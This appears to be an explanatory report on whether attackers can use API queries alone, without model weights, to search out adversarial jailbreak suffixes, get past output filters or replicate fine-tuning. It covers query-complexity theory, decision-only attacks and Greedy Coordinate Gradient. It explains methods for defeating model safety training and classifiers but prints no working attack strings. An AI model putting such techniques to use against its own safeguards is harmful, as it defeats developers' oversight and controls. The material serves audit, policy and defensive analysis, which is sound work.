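# Can query-only optimization reproduce gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning through restricted model APIs?

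## What does a model API let a user see and change?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the company's servers return an answer. A query is one request and its answer. Customers never receive the model itself, which developers and some policy researchers consider a safety measure because the most direct methods for breaking a model's safety training, or for retraining the model, need mathematical information that only someone with a copy of the model can compute. How well this protects the model depends on how much of that information, or of its practical benefit, a patient user can recover from queries alone.

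### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 of them or more. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. For the text "The cat sat on the", a model might produce something like this (the numbers are invented):

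| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| floor | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| sofa | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| all other tokens together | 0.20 | |

The software around the model draws one token at random in these proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It produces a long answer by repeating this step. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and at temperature zero the software takes "mat" every time.

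The last column holds the log-probability, or logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. Logprobs are convenient because they add up where probabilities multiply. Suppose someone wants the model to write "sofa" and then a full stop, and the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.50 once "sofa" is in place. The whole string has probability 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and its logprob is −2.30 − 0.69, or about −3.00. Flip the sign and the result is a loss of 3.00, a number that shrinks as the wanted text becomes more likely. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, use this loss to measure how close a prompt comes to producing a target string. With x for the prompt, y for the target and θ for the model's weights, it reads:

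L(x, y; θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights θ and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. The calculation runs backward through every layer and yields all the slopes in one pass, but it needs the weights. A user without them can only try a change and see whether the loss moved, and estimating slopes this way takes many queries.

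### Changing the input and changing the weights

Attacks and fine-tuning can use the same loss. An attacker can hold the weights θ fixed and search for an input x that makes the desired output likely. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, adjusting θ on a fixed set of examples until the model gives the desired answer to each one.

Weights are continuous, so a gradient step can change each one by a tiny amount, but tokens are discrete, and nothing lies halfway between "mat" and "sofa". Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this discreteness makes gradient-based attacks harder on text than on images, where an attacker can shift every pixel slightly. There are also too many possible inputs to try them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

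The two searches also differ in what they produce. An optimized input works only while it is in the prompt, so the attacker has to send it each time. The company's filters can inspect it, and the company can later train the model to resist it. New weights affect the answer to every input, including ordinary requests. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

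The line between prompting and fine-tuning is less sharp in practice than the mathematics suggests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an application built on OpenAI's GPT-3 in which a fixed prompt with a few sample questions and answers turns a general model into a chatbot meant to discuss only mathematics. The model looks specialized to the application's users, although its weights have not changed. The approach relies on the model generalizing from the samples, which neither prompting nor fine-tuning guarantees.

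A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker puts into the model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the person or company it is working for. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives inside other material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The user is then the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the standard US government catalogue of such attacks, covers both direct and indirect injection, according to an OECD summary.

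An adversarial suffix is a token sequence, found by search, that an attacker appends to a prompt. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, write the resulting prompt as x′ = x ⊕ s with |s| ≤ N, where x is the original prompt and s is a suffix of at most N tokens. Many suffixes look like gibberish because the search selects them only for their effect on the model.

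### Levels of access

How well anyone can run these searches depends on what comes back from the model.

| Access | What the user can read | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal activations, exact gradients, every probability | Inputs, weights and any filter around the model |
| Score | Generated text plus numbers, such as logprobs or classifier scores | Inputs, some sampling settings, sometimes a bias on chosen tokens |
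| Text-only | Generated text | Inputs and a few settings |
| Decision-only | One bit per query, such as flagged or not flagged | Inputs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from the retrained model | Inputs, and the weights indirectly, through training examples |

Papers often use "black-box" for everything below the first row, but not consistently. Casper and colleagues classify access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", while Zhang and colleagues call an attack black-box whether or not the API returns scores.

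OpenAI offers fairly generous access to scores. According to its API reference page *Create chat completion*, a user can request the logprob of each token in the answer and, at each position, up to 20 of the most likely tokens with their logprobs. This is still much less than the full distribution. The list would include "sofa" but not a token ranked 5,000th, and attackers often want outputs to which the model assigns low probability.

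The same interface has a setting called logit bias, which lets the user add any number from −100 to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. A logit is the raw score z that the model gives a token before the software converts scores to probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding 1 to the logit of "sofa" raises its probability from 0.10 to about 0.23, and adding 100 makes it almost certain to be chosen. The bias doesn't change the model itself, since it is applied after the model has finished its computation and lasts for a single request.

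Not every model provides logprobs, and the newest tend not to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprob settings when reasoning is on, meaning that the model generates working text before its answer. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so their users have text-only access. Users can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Anthropic exposes less. Its compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface work with Claude, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs, top logprobs and logit bias as settings that the layer ignores. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude's API as a case of a provider deliberately minimizing what it exposes. Recent Claude models also reject any temperature below 1 through this layer, so a user cannot request the single most likely continuation and gets random samples instead. In the cat example, a user with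 score access reads the 0.10 for "sofa" from one query. A user with text-only access sees "sofa" in roughly one answer out of ten, and needs about 900 answers to estimate its probability with a standard error of 0.01.

Users typically have decision-only access to the filters around a model. OpenAI's guide describes classifiers (separate programs that sort text into categories) that check GPT-5.6 outputs for cyber and biology misuse during generation and can block a response. The user learns that a response was blocked but doesn't see a score. One product can therefore give text-only access to the model and decision-only access to its filter, and an attacker may have to get past both.

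Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change weights they cannot read, so it doesn't fit on this scale. The customer uploads examples, the provider computes the gradients and trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then queries the result. OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning for its self-serve customers. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned before. On July 2, it did the same for organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

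### The case for keeping weights behind an API

The policy argument for API-only release, called structured access, comes from Shevlane's chapter. Shevlane observes that a model is both information, in a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use. Publishing the file gives away both. Publishing part of it seldom helps, because users have either too little to run the model or enough to do whatever they like with it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to generate text because they were concerned about offensive outputs. Determined users could find substitute code online. An API separates the tool from the file, so people can use the model without being able to rebuild it.

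API access gives the developer two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. The developer can vet customers, monitor traffic, cap the number of queries, block accounts and withdraw a capability found to be dangerous. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, since a user who could retrain the model would remove its safety features, and a user with a private copy would escape monitoring. Shevlane already considered model stealing, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs, and suggested query quotas as one defence.

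Keeping the weights on the server is therefore not enough. Users must also be unable to get the same effect as retraining from a cleverly chosen input, or to build a good enough copy of the model from its answers. Where an attempt could work given enough queries, the company has to notice in time. Shevlane treats these requirements mostly as matters of good interface design, and the chapter contains no measurements of how hard they are to meet.

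Another objection to structured access is that it lets a few companies decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release leaves each user free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. Results on query counts will not settle this dispute, because it is about who should decide.

The technical claim has also become part of a political argument. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading US systems, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the US government to leave open-weight models unrestricted. Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights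 models*, chief executive Dario Amodei opposed a ban but wrote that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones. Like Shevlane, he argued that guardrails are hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them after release. Amodei was also responding to the charge that Anthropic, which sells closed models, wanted protection from competitors, and he conceded that testing should decide whether open models add risk. The same statement asks for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. That request makes little sense unless outsiders can copy much of a model's ability through its API.

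OpenAI signed the letter, but its safety plans also rely on controlling access. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the choice of safeguards depend on how OpenAI releases a model, and lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the tools the company uses after launch. A company can do little of this when a model runs on someone else's computer.

### Auditors face the same limits

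An outside auditor with only API access can see and change only what a customer can. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, publicly known external audits of leading proprietary models had mostly examined inputs and outputs. With queries alone, an auditor can run test sets, write attacks by hand, reuse attacks built on other models, and search without gradients. Any probabilities the API returns can guide that search. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings all need white-box access, or an arrangement that imitates it. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions.

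Casper and colleagues also describe many query-based attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones, because they use many queries to estimate a gradient that an attacker with the weights could compute directly. But they acknowledge that some gradient-free attacks are competitive, particularly against language models. If query-based attacks perform nearly as well as white-box ones, an auditor with API access can find most of the inputs that a white-box attacker would find, but keeping the weights private does little to stop input attacks. A large performance gap would mean that the API offers real protection and that an audit through it will understate what someone who stole the weights could do.

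*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more favourable case for black-box audits. It argues that every audit should have at least query access, because queries are easy to repeat and the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in use. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues think auditors should generally have more than query access, and propose research APIs that would let auditors run white-box procedures on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. Such an API is hard to design. They note that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but sharing certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model's parameters.

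## How does optimization work without gradients, and how many queries does it need?

Zeroth-order, or derivative-free, optimization methods use only a function's values, never its gradient. They were among the earliest optimization methods, according to *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011). They fell out of use after the early 1980s, when it became clear that a program can compute the whole gradient of a differentiable function with at most about four times the computation needed to evaluate the function once. They came back partly for use with software that people can run but not modify, which is also an API customer's situation.

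*Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives the standard definitions. An oracle is whatever answers the queries. Given a point x, a zeroth-order oracle returns only the value f(x), while a first-order oracle returns the value and the gradient ∇f(x). Query complexity is the number of calls a method needs to get within a chosen tolerance of the minimum for every function in a given class. It ignores all other computation, so it is a suitable measure for an attacker who pays for API calls and runs everything else locally.

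The theory is clearest when x is a list of d numbers that can change by tiny amounts, such as the pixels of an image or the weights of a model. Text has to be treated separately because tokens can't change by tiny amounts.

### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

Draw a random direction u by taking each of its d entries from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Query the loss a small step s forward along u and the same step backward, and compute

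g = [f(x + su) − f(x − su)] / (2s) · u

The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives a list of d numbers that can replace the gradient.

To see how good a stand-in it is, take a linear function, f(x) = a·x + c, where a·x means a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d. Its gradient is a everywhere. In the difference everything cancels except 2s(a·u), so

g = (a·u) u

In two dimensions, with a = (2, 1) and u = (1, −0.5), the slope along u is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the estimate is (1.5, −0.75). Its second entry has the wrong sign because one pair of queries measures the slope in only one direction.

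The errors in g average out over many draws of u. Entry i of g is the sum of aⱼuⱼuᵢ over all j. The entries of u are independent with mean 0, so uⱼuᵢ averages 0 whenever j and i differ, and uᵢ² averages 1. The mean of entry i is therefore aᵢ, so the mean of g is exactly the gradient.

The size of a typical mistake takes one more step. A Gaussian looks the same from every angle, so we can turn the axes until a lies along the first one. Then

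‖g‖² = ‖a‖² u₁² (u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

The average of u₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, so ‖g‖² averages (d + 2)‖a‖². Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖a‖², leaves an expected squared error of (d + 1)‖a‖². Averaging n independent pairs divides this by n:

relative squared error = (d + 1) / n

The same result follows from an identity that Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) derive in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*.

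With d = 1,000, estimating the gradient with a relative squared error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 queries. All of those queries go into a single step, and the estimate is still off by about a third of the gradient's length.

Random directions are a poor way to estimate a gradient accurately. An attacker can instead move each coordinate forward and back in turn, which takes 2d queries (2,000 here) and gives the exact gradient of a linear function. Berahas and colleagues found that random directions need at least on the order of d samples to match this accuracy, with larger constants, and concluded that random directions offer no advantage in standard methods that depend on accurate gradients.

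### Why many noisy steps are cheaper

An optimizer can reduce the loss without an accurate gradient. Many steps based on rough gradient estimates can do this with fewer queries than one step based on an accurate estimate.

Suppose the slope of f changes at a rate of at most L, so that L caps the curvature. After a step of size η against the estimate g, the new loss is at most

f(x) − η ∇f·g + (L/2) η² ‖g‖²

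The middle term is the gain from moving downhill, and the last term is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. For small s, the averages from the linear case apply, so ∇f·g averages ‖∇f‖² and ‖g‖² averages (d + 2)‖∇f‖². The best step size is then 1/(L(d + 2)), and the guaranteed average drop in the loss is ‖∇f‖² / (2L(d + 2)). Ordinary gradient descent guarantees a drop of ‖∇f‖² / (2L) per step, so the guaranteed average drop from one pair of queries is 1/(d + 2) as large.

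At d = 1,000, matching the progress of one gradient step therefore takes about 1,000 tiny steps and 2,000 queries. The careful estimate above uses ten times as many queries and makes slightly less progress, about 91% of a gradient step, because it still contains some error.

In general, averaging n pairs before each step gives n/(n + d + 1) of a gradient step for 2n queries. Using a single pair per step requires the fewest queries overall. Averaging 1,000 pairs roughly doubles the total number of queries, but the attacker can send all 2,000 queries for a step at once instead of waiting for each answer. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, also found one pair per step the most efficient setting in brief tests on language models.

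Nesterov proved, in a paper he later expanded with Vladimir Spokoiny, that random-direction methods usually need at most about d times as many iterations as the corresponding gradient methods, where d is the number of variables being optimized. In tests on a standard hard quadratic function, the simple random method needed about 4d iterations for every iteration of gradient descent. Nesterov attributed the extra factor of four to a cautious step size.

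*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studies the case where each evaluation is noisy because it uses a random sample of data. To get within ε of the minimum, a gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations and the two-point method needs d/ε². The paper also proves that no method using pairs of values can improve on the two-point method by more than a constant factor or, in some settings, a logarithmic factor.

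This result depends on evaluating both points of a pair on the same random sample, so that the noise largely cancels in the difference. With only one evaluation per sample, the number of queries needed rises to at least the order of d²/ε², which at d = 1,000 is another factor of 1,000. An attacker who reads exact log-probabilities avoids this problem, but one who has to estimate a probability from sampled text is closer to the single-evaluation case, because the random draws behind two answers are normally unrelated.

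### Can a cleverer method avoid the factor d?

For a long time it was unclear whether the factor d was unavoidable or only a weakness of known algorithms. A gradient contains d numbers and a function value is only one, but an exact value has unlimited digits and can depend on all d coordinates at once, so a well-chosen sequence of queries might extract more than one slope's worth of information from each query.

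Several proofs from 2026 show that methods that see only function values can need nearly d times as many queries as gradient methods, where d is the number of variables. The proofs cover convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves that any deterministic method that sees only exact values needs at least on the order of d²/log d queries to reach an accuracy of about 1/√d, while gradient methods need on the order of d. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger published a version checked in the proof language Lean. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for methods that make random choices, over a wider range of accuracies.

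These two results allow functions with sharp corners. Smooth functions are easier to optimize with or without gradients, but the gap between the two remains. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a method that uses d + 1 queries for each step of an accelerated gradient method, which builds up momentum. Write A = LR²/ε, where R is the distance from the start to the minimum. A larger A means a more demanding target. The method needs at most (d + 1) × 2√A queries, with 2√A rounded up. For d = 1,000 and A = 10,000, this is 200 steps at 1,001 queries each, or 200,200 queries. If the function also curves upward by some minimum amount in every direction, the search is faster but the factor d remains, according to *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026).

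All these worst-case lower bounds show that no method can beat the factor d on every convex function. A language model's loss is not convex and was not constructed to be hard for zeroth-order search, so a real attack may need many more or far fewer queries than the theory suggests.

### Effective dimension

Optimization can need far fewer queries mainly because a loss may depend on only a few directions. The calculation above assumed that the function might curve by the maximum L in every direction. Suppose the curvatures along d perpendicular directions are all non-negative, and let r be their sum divided by the largest one. If the function curves equally in every direction, r equals d, but if it curves equally in 50 directions and is nearly flat in the rest, r is about 50. With the actual curvatures, the calculation shows that one pair of queries makes at least 1/(r + 2) of the progress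 of a gradient step, rather than 1/(d + 2). With a million coordinates and r = 50, the upper bound on the number of pairs needed to match one gradient step drops from about a million to 52.

The relative squared error of the estimate g is still (d + 1)/n, but most of that error now lies in directions where the loss hardly changes, so it does little harm. The quantity r, called the effective rank, is one version of effective dimension. Malladi and colleagues use a local form of effective rank to explain why zeroth-order fine-tuning of large language models works.

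An attacker can also impose a low dimension, for example by searching over a coarse grid of image patches instead of every pixel. This saves queries but may exclude the best solutions. Naturally low effective dimension doesn't carry this risk, and the attacker doesn't need to know which directions matter to benefit from it.

### Evolution strategies and other ways to spend queries

Evolution strategies (ES) keep a center point μ and scatter a population of N candidates around it, each at μ + σv, where v is a Gaussian direction and σ sets the width of the cloud. They score every candidate and move the center toward the better ones. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) write the update, for a score f that should go up, as

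μ ← μ + α · (1/(σN)) Σᵢ f(μ + σvᵢ) vᵢ

where α is the step size. If the population contains −v for every v, this is the two-point estimator averaged over many directions, so the query counts above carry over. Each candidate's evaluation is independent and returns only one number, which makes the work easy to spread over many machines or accounts. Sarkar and colleagues ran populations of over a million on models they controlled. An earlier, influential project had stopped at 1,440.

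ES improves the average score over the cloud of candidates, which changes smoothly even where the score itself jumps, as a count of correct answers does. The cloud's width, σ, must be chosen carefully in high dimensions, because a Gaussian direction has a length of about √d, which puts the candidates about σ√d from the center. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of functions, the update approaches the gradient as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d.

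Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also adjusts the shape of the cloud. It stretches the cloud along directions in which recent candidates did well and narrows it elsewhere, so later queries are more likely to test good candidates. The full shape has d(d + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, or 500,500 at d = 1,000, so people mostly use CMA-ES on small problems. Sarkar and colleagues describe one project that applied it to a language model after reducing the trainable part to a short list of numbers.

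Genetic algorithms keep a set of candidates instead of a single center. They discard the worst and make new ones by randomly altering the survivors or splicing two of them together. They never subtract one candidate from another, so they work as well on token sequences as on lists of numbers.

Random search is simpler still. It keeps one candidate, proposes a random change and accepts it if the loss falls. Nesterov describes an early version that draws the new point from a Gaussian around the current one. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) reports that although these methods don't estimate a gradient, those with convergence guarantees still need a number of iterations proportional to the dimension d on smooth convex functions, up to logarithmic factors.

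None of these methods by itself avoids the need for more queries as the dimension grows. In practice, they differ in how many queries they can send at once, whether they need scores or only a ranking, and whether they can handle objects that don't change smoothly.

### Searching over text

The smallest possible change to an adversarial suffix is to replace one token. A suffix of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 20 × 99,999 = 1,999,980 possible single-token replacements. Trying them all would take about two million queries for a single optimization step.

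An attacker with the weights also faces this problem. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every possible token at every position, and the attacker can treat the loss as linear to predict how each of the two million replacements would change it. The predictions are rough because swapping a whole token is a large jump. White-box attacks therefore commonly use them to shortlist replacements, then run the model on candidates from the shortlist and keep one that actually lowers the loss.

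An attacker without the gradient has to choose candidates some other way, such as at random. If a fraction p of all candidates would improve the loss, random search needs 1/p tries on average to find an improvement. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to shortlist candidates, and if a fraction q of the shortlist would improve the loss, they need 1/q tries on average. The gradient therefore reduces the average number of tries by a factor of q/p. The values below are invented for illustration.

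| Stage of the search | Random hit rate p | Shortlist hit rate q | Random tries per improvement | Shortlist tries per improvement | Value of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 20% | 20 | 5 | 4× |
| Late | 0.1% | 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 20× |

The calculation depends on the share of the two million neighbors that help, not on their total number or the factor d. A random search can therefore make progress after trying a tiny fraction of them. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a common size, a 20-token suffix corresponds to 81,920 coordinates, and the continuous theory would suggest that a gradient is worth tens of thousands of queries. But a token search can't follow the gradient in small steps, so the gradient may be worth much less. The hit rates have to be measured experimentally.

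The rates also change during a search, because good replacements become scarcer as the suffix improves. Suppose an attack needs 50 improvements at the early rates and 50 at the late ones. Random search would take 1,000 tries for the early part and 50,000 for the late part, while a search with the shortlist would take 250 and 2,500. Nearly all the tries, and nearly all the savings from using the gradient, come in the late part. An attack with an easy target may therefore lose little by doing without gradients, even where a harder target would be infeasible without them.

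Hit rates don't measure how large each improvement is. A shortlist could have an ordinary hit rate but contain the biggest drops in the loss, in which case q/p would understate the gradient's value. This matters especially when an attacker tests a batch and keeps only the best candidate. With p = 1%, a batch of 512 random candidates contains at least one improvement about 99.4% of the time, so at that stage the gradient can help mainly by finding larger improvements.

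Anything else that raises the hit rate can replace part of the gradient. Without the target's weights, an attacker might take the shortlist from a surrogate model run locally in place of the target, or have another language model propose plausible wording.

Worst-case theory gives no reason to expect efficient attacks on text. Kerger extended the lower bound to problems that mix d continuous variables with n discrete ones, and found that the number of queries needed grows by a factor of about 2ⁿ. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can beat solving the continuous problem separately for every combination of n yes-or-no choices. Practical text search relies on the fact that a suffix close to a good one is often fairly good too, which need not hold in the worst case.

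### Comparisons instead of numbers

Some attackers can learn which of two inputs scores better without seeing either score, and they need relatively few extra queries to estimate the gradient. The two-point estimator then uses only the sign of the difference, so each pair contributes either +u or −u. For a linear function, the expected value of these contributions still points exactly along the gradient. The relative squared error with n pairs is (πd/2 − 1)/n, compared with (d + 1)/n for exact values. At d = 1,000, an error of 0.1 takes about 15,700 pairs instead of 10,000.

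The attacker does lose the gradient's length. A function f and the function 10f give the same answer to every comparison, though one is ten times as steep. This was an obstacle to faster methods, since accelerated gradient descent uses the length to set its steps. Richtárik and Mahran found a way around it. Their method estimates the gradient's direction from comparisons and searches along it for the lowest point. It then searches a plane through the starting point, spanned by the direction to the point it has just found and a running sum of all past gradient directions. Comparisons are enough for every part. For smooth convex functions it needs on the order of

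√A · [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)]

comparisons, which matches the requirement for exact values up to logarithmic factors. Up to those same factors no method can do better when A lies between 32 and d², because anyone with two exact values can work out the comparison.

Wrong answers are a more serious problem. If each comparison is correct with at least some fixed probability above one half, Richtárik and Mahran show that the attacker can repeat it, take a majority vote and keep the fast rate. But errors usually become more common as the two inputs get closer in quality. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) models this by letting the reliability of a comparison fall toward a coin flip as the two values get closer. With Gaussian noise, the remaining error after T queries can then fall no faster than √(d/T), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times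 as many queries. Noisy numerical scores have the same limit, so when the objective is noisy, the noise is a bigger obstacle than the lack of numerical scores.

Suppose an API returns only sampled text, and one prompt produces a desired word in 10% of answers while a slightly better prompt produces it in 11%. An attacker needs about 7,500 answers to each prompt to separate the two rates by two standard errors. If the better prompt reaches only 10.5%, the attacker needs about four times as many. Early in a search, the differences between prompts may be large enough to detect with a few dozen answers, but later differences can be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

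### One bit per query and flat objectives

Decision-only access is weaker than comparison access. A filter that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged" compares an input's hidden score with a fixed threshold, not with another input's score. If one input scores far above the threshold and another just above it, the filter flags both.

Useful information exists only near the boundary where the answer changes. With images, an attacker can reach it by starting from an image that already gets the desired answer and blending it with the original. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the path in about ten queries. Around a boundary point, small random changes get different answers depending on which side they fall. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) write the usual estimate in *Rewriting the Budget* as

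estimated direction = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ

where δ is a small step and φ is +1 for a desired answer and −1 for any other. This is nearly the sign estimator above, with the boundary serving as the second point of each comparison. The attacker moves in the estimated direction, finds the boundary again closer to the original image, and repeats. The attacker can compute the distance to the original image without any queries, so one bit from the classifier is enough to guide the search.

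This scheme works poorly for text because two prompts can't be blended smoothly, and an attacker who wants a harmful answer may have no successful prompt to start from. Replacing a forbidden request with an innocent one gets past the filter, but it doesn't produce the harmful answer.

Away from the boundary, the objective is flat. If every nearby input is refused, f(x + su) and f(x − su) are equal, so the estimate g is zero no matter how many pairs the attacker averages. An evolution strategy samples more widely, which can help if some of its candidates land on the other side of the boundary. If none do, the attacker can only keep guessing, because the failures don't show which direction to search. The expected number of guesses is again 1/p, where p is now the chance that a random candidate succeeds outright. After 3,000 failures in a row, the attacker can say with about 95% confidence that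 p is below one in 1,000.

An objective that returns numbers can be flat too. If an API reports only the 20 most likely tokens and the wanted token never appears among them, a replacement that makes it ten times as likely may produce no visible change. Noise similarly hides small slopes. Berahas and colleagues show that the error of a two-sided difference has one part that grows with s², from curvature, and another that grows as ε/s, where s is the step size and ε is the size of the noise. The estimate therefore suffers if the step is too large or too small. Even with the best step size, an accurate estimate isn't guaranteed once the gradient falls below a certain size, and the search can stall there.

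### Query attacks on image classifiers

Researchers developed many of these attacks on image classifiers before applying them to language models. The aim was to change an image slightly so that the classifier would assign it to the wrong category.

ZOO (zeroth-order optimization, 2017) estimated slopes from the classifier's scores, one pixel value at a time. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values, so a full two-sided estimate would take 536,406 queries for a single step. ZOO therefore updated a few values at a time and, for large images, searched over a smaller grid. Ilyas and colleagues (2018) estimated gradients with Gaussian pairs, as in the estimator above, and also studied classifiers that reveal only part of their scores or only a label. Square Attack (2020) used random search instead of gradient estimates, changing square patches and keeping the changes that improved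 the score.

Early decision-only attacks needed many more queries. The Boundary Attack (2018) moved along the boundary by random trial and error, and Salmani and colleagues report that it needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find very small changes on large datasets such as ImageNet. HopSkipJump (2020) added the sign-based estimate of a direction. Salmani and colleagues credit it and other later methods with cutting the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They also note that about half of the queries in such attacks typically land on the flagged side, which matters if a flagged query is worse for the attacker than an ordinary one.

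A 224 by 224 color image, a common size in this research, has 150,528 values. An attack that succeeds within 10,000 queries uses about one query for every 15 values, too few to measure the slope along each one. It can succeed because it only has to find a direction that crosses the decision boundary with a small enough change to the image. It doesn't need the whole gradient or the smallest possible change.

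## When the API returns scores, how much does losing the gradient matter?

Only experiments can show how much an attack on text gains from the gradient, and most of them concern one white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, and more than 30 attacks have been derived from it. One of GCG's two stages already needs only scores.

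### How GCG works

GCG searches for an adversarial suffix that makes a chosen target text more likely, which means lowering the loss L defined earlier. In a jailbreak, the target is usually the opening words of a compliant answer, in the hope that the model will continue from there.

Each round starts with the gradient, which GCG uses to predict the effect of every single-token swap. A model turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. Write eᵢ for the embedding of the current token at position i, and e_v for the embedding of a possible replacement. The linear prediction is

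change in L ≈ ∇L · (e_v − eᵢ)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ. GCG keeps the most promising swaps at each position, commonly 256 of them, which cuts the two million possible swaps in a 20-token suffix to a shortlist of 5,120.

GCG then draws a random batch of swaps, often 512, from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss. The next round starts from the resulting suffix. With 512 swaps per round, a 500-round run requires 256,000 loss evaluations. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) puts the time at tens of minutes per prompt.

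The checking stage uses only loss values, so anyone with enough score access can do it through an API. It also accounts for nearly all of the computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Getting the gradient takes one of each, which is equivalent to three forward passes, while the checking takes 512.

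### Why the gradient is a weak guide

Swapping a whole token can move the embedding so far that the linear estimate ranks replacements in the wrong order. Suppose an embedding were a single number x, the loss were (x − 1)², and the current token were at x = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The linear estimate predicts that a replacement at x = 1 will lower the loss by 2 and one at x = 3 will lower it by 6. The first swap actually lowers the loss to 0 and the second raises it to 4, so the estimate ranks the harmful swap above the best possible one.

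*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a related fault in GCG's ranking. The estimate multiplies direction by distance, so a distant token can outrank one that lies in a better direction. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) infers from GCG's need to test hundreds of swaps that the gradient doesn't accurately predict their effects. If it did, the top-ranked swap would be the best one.

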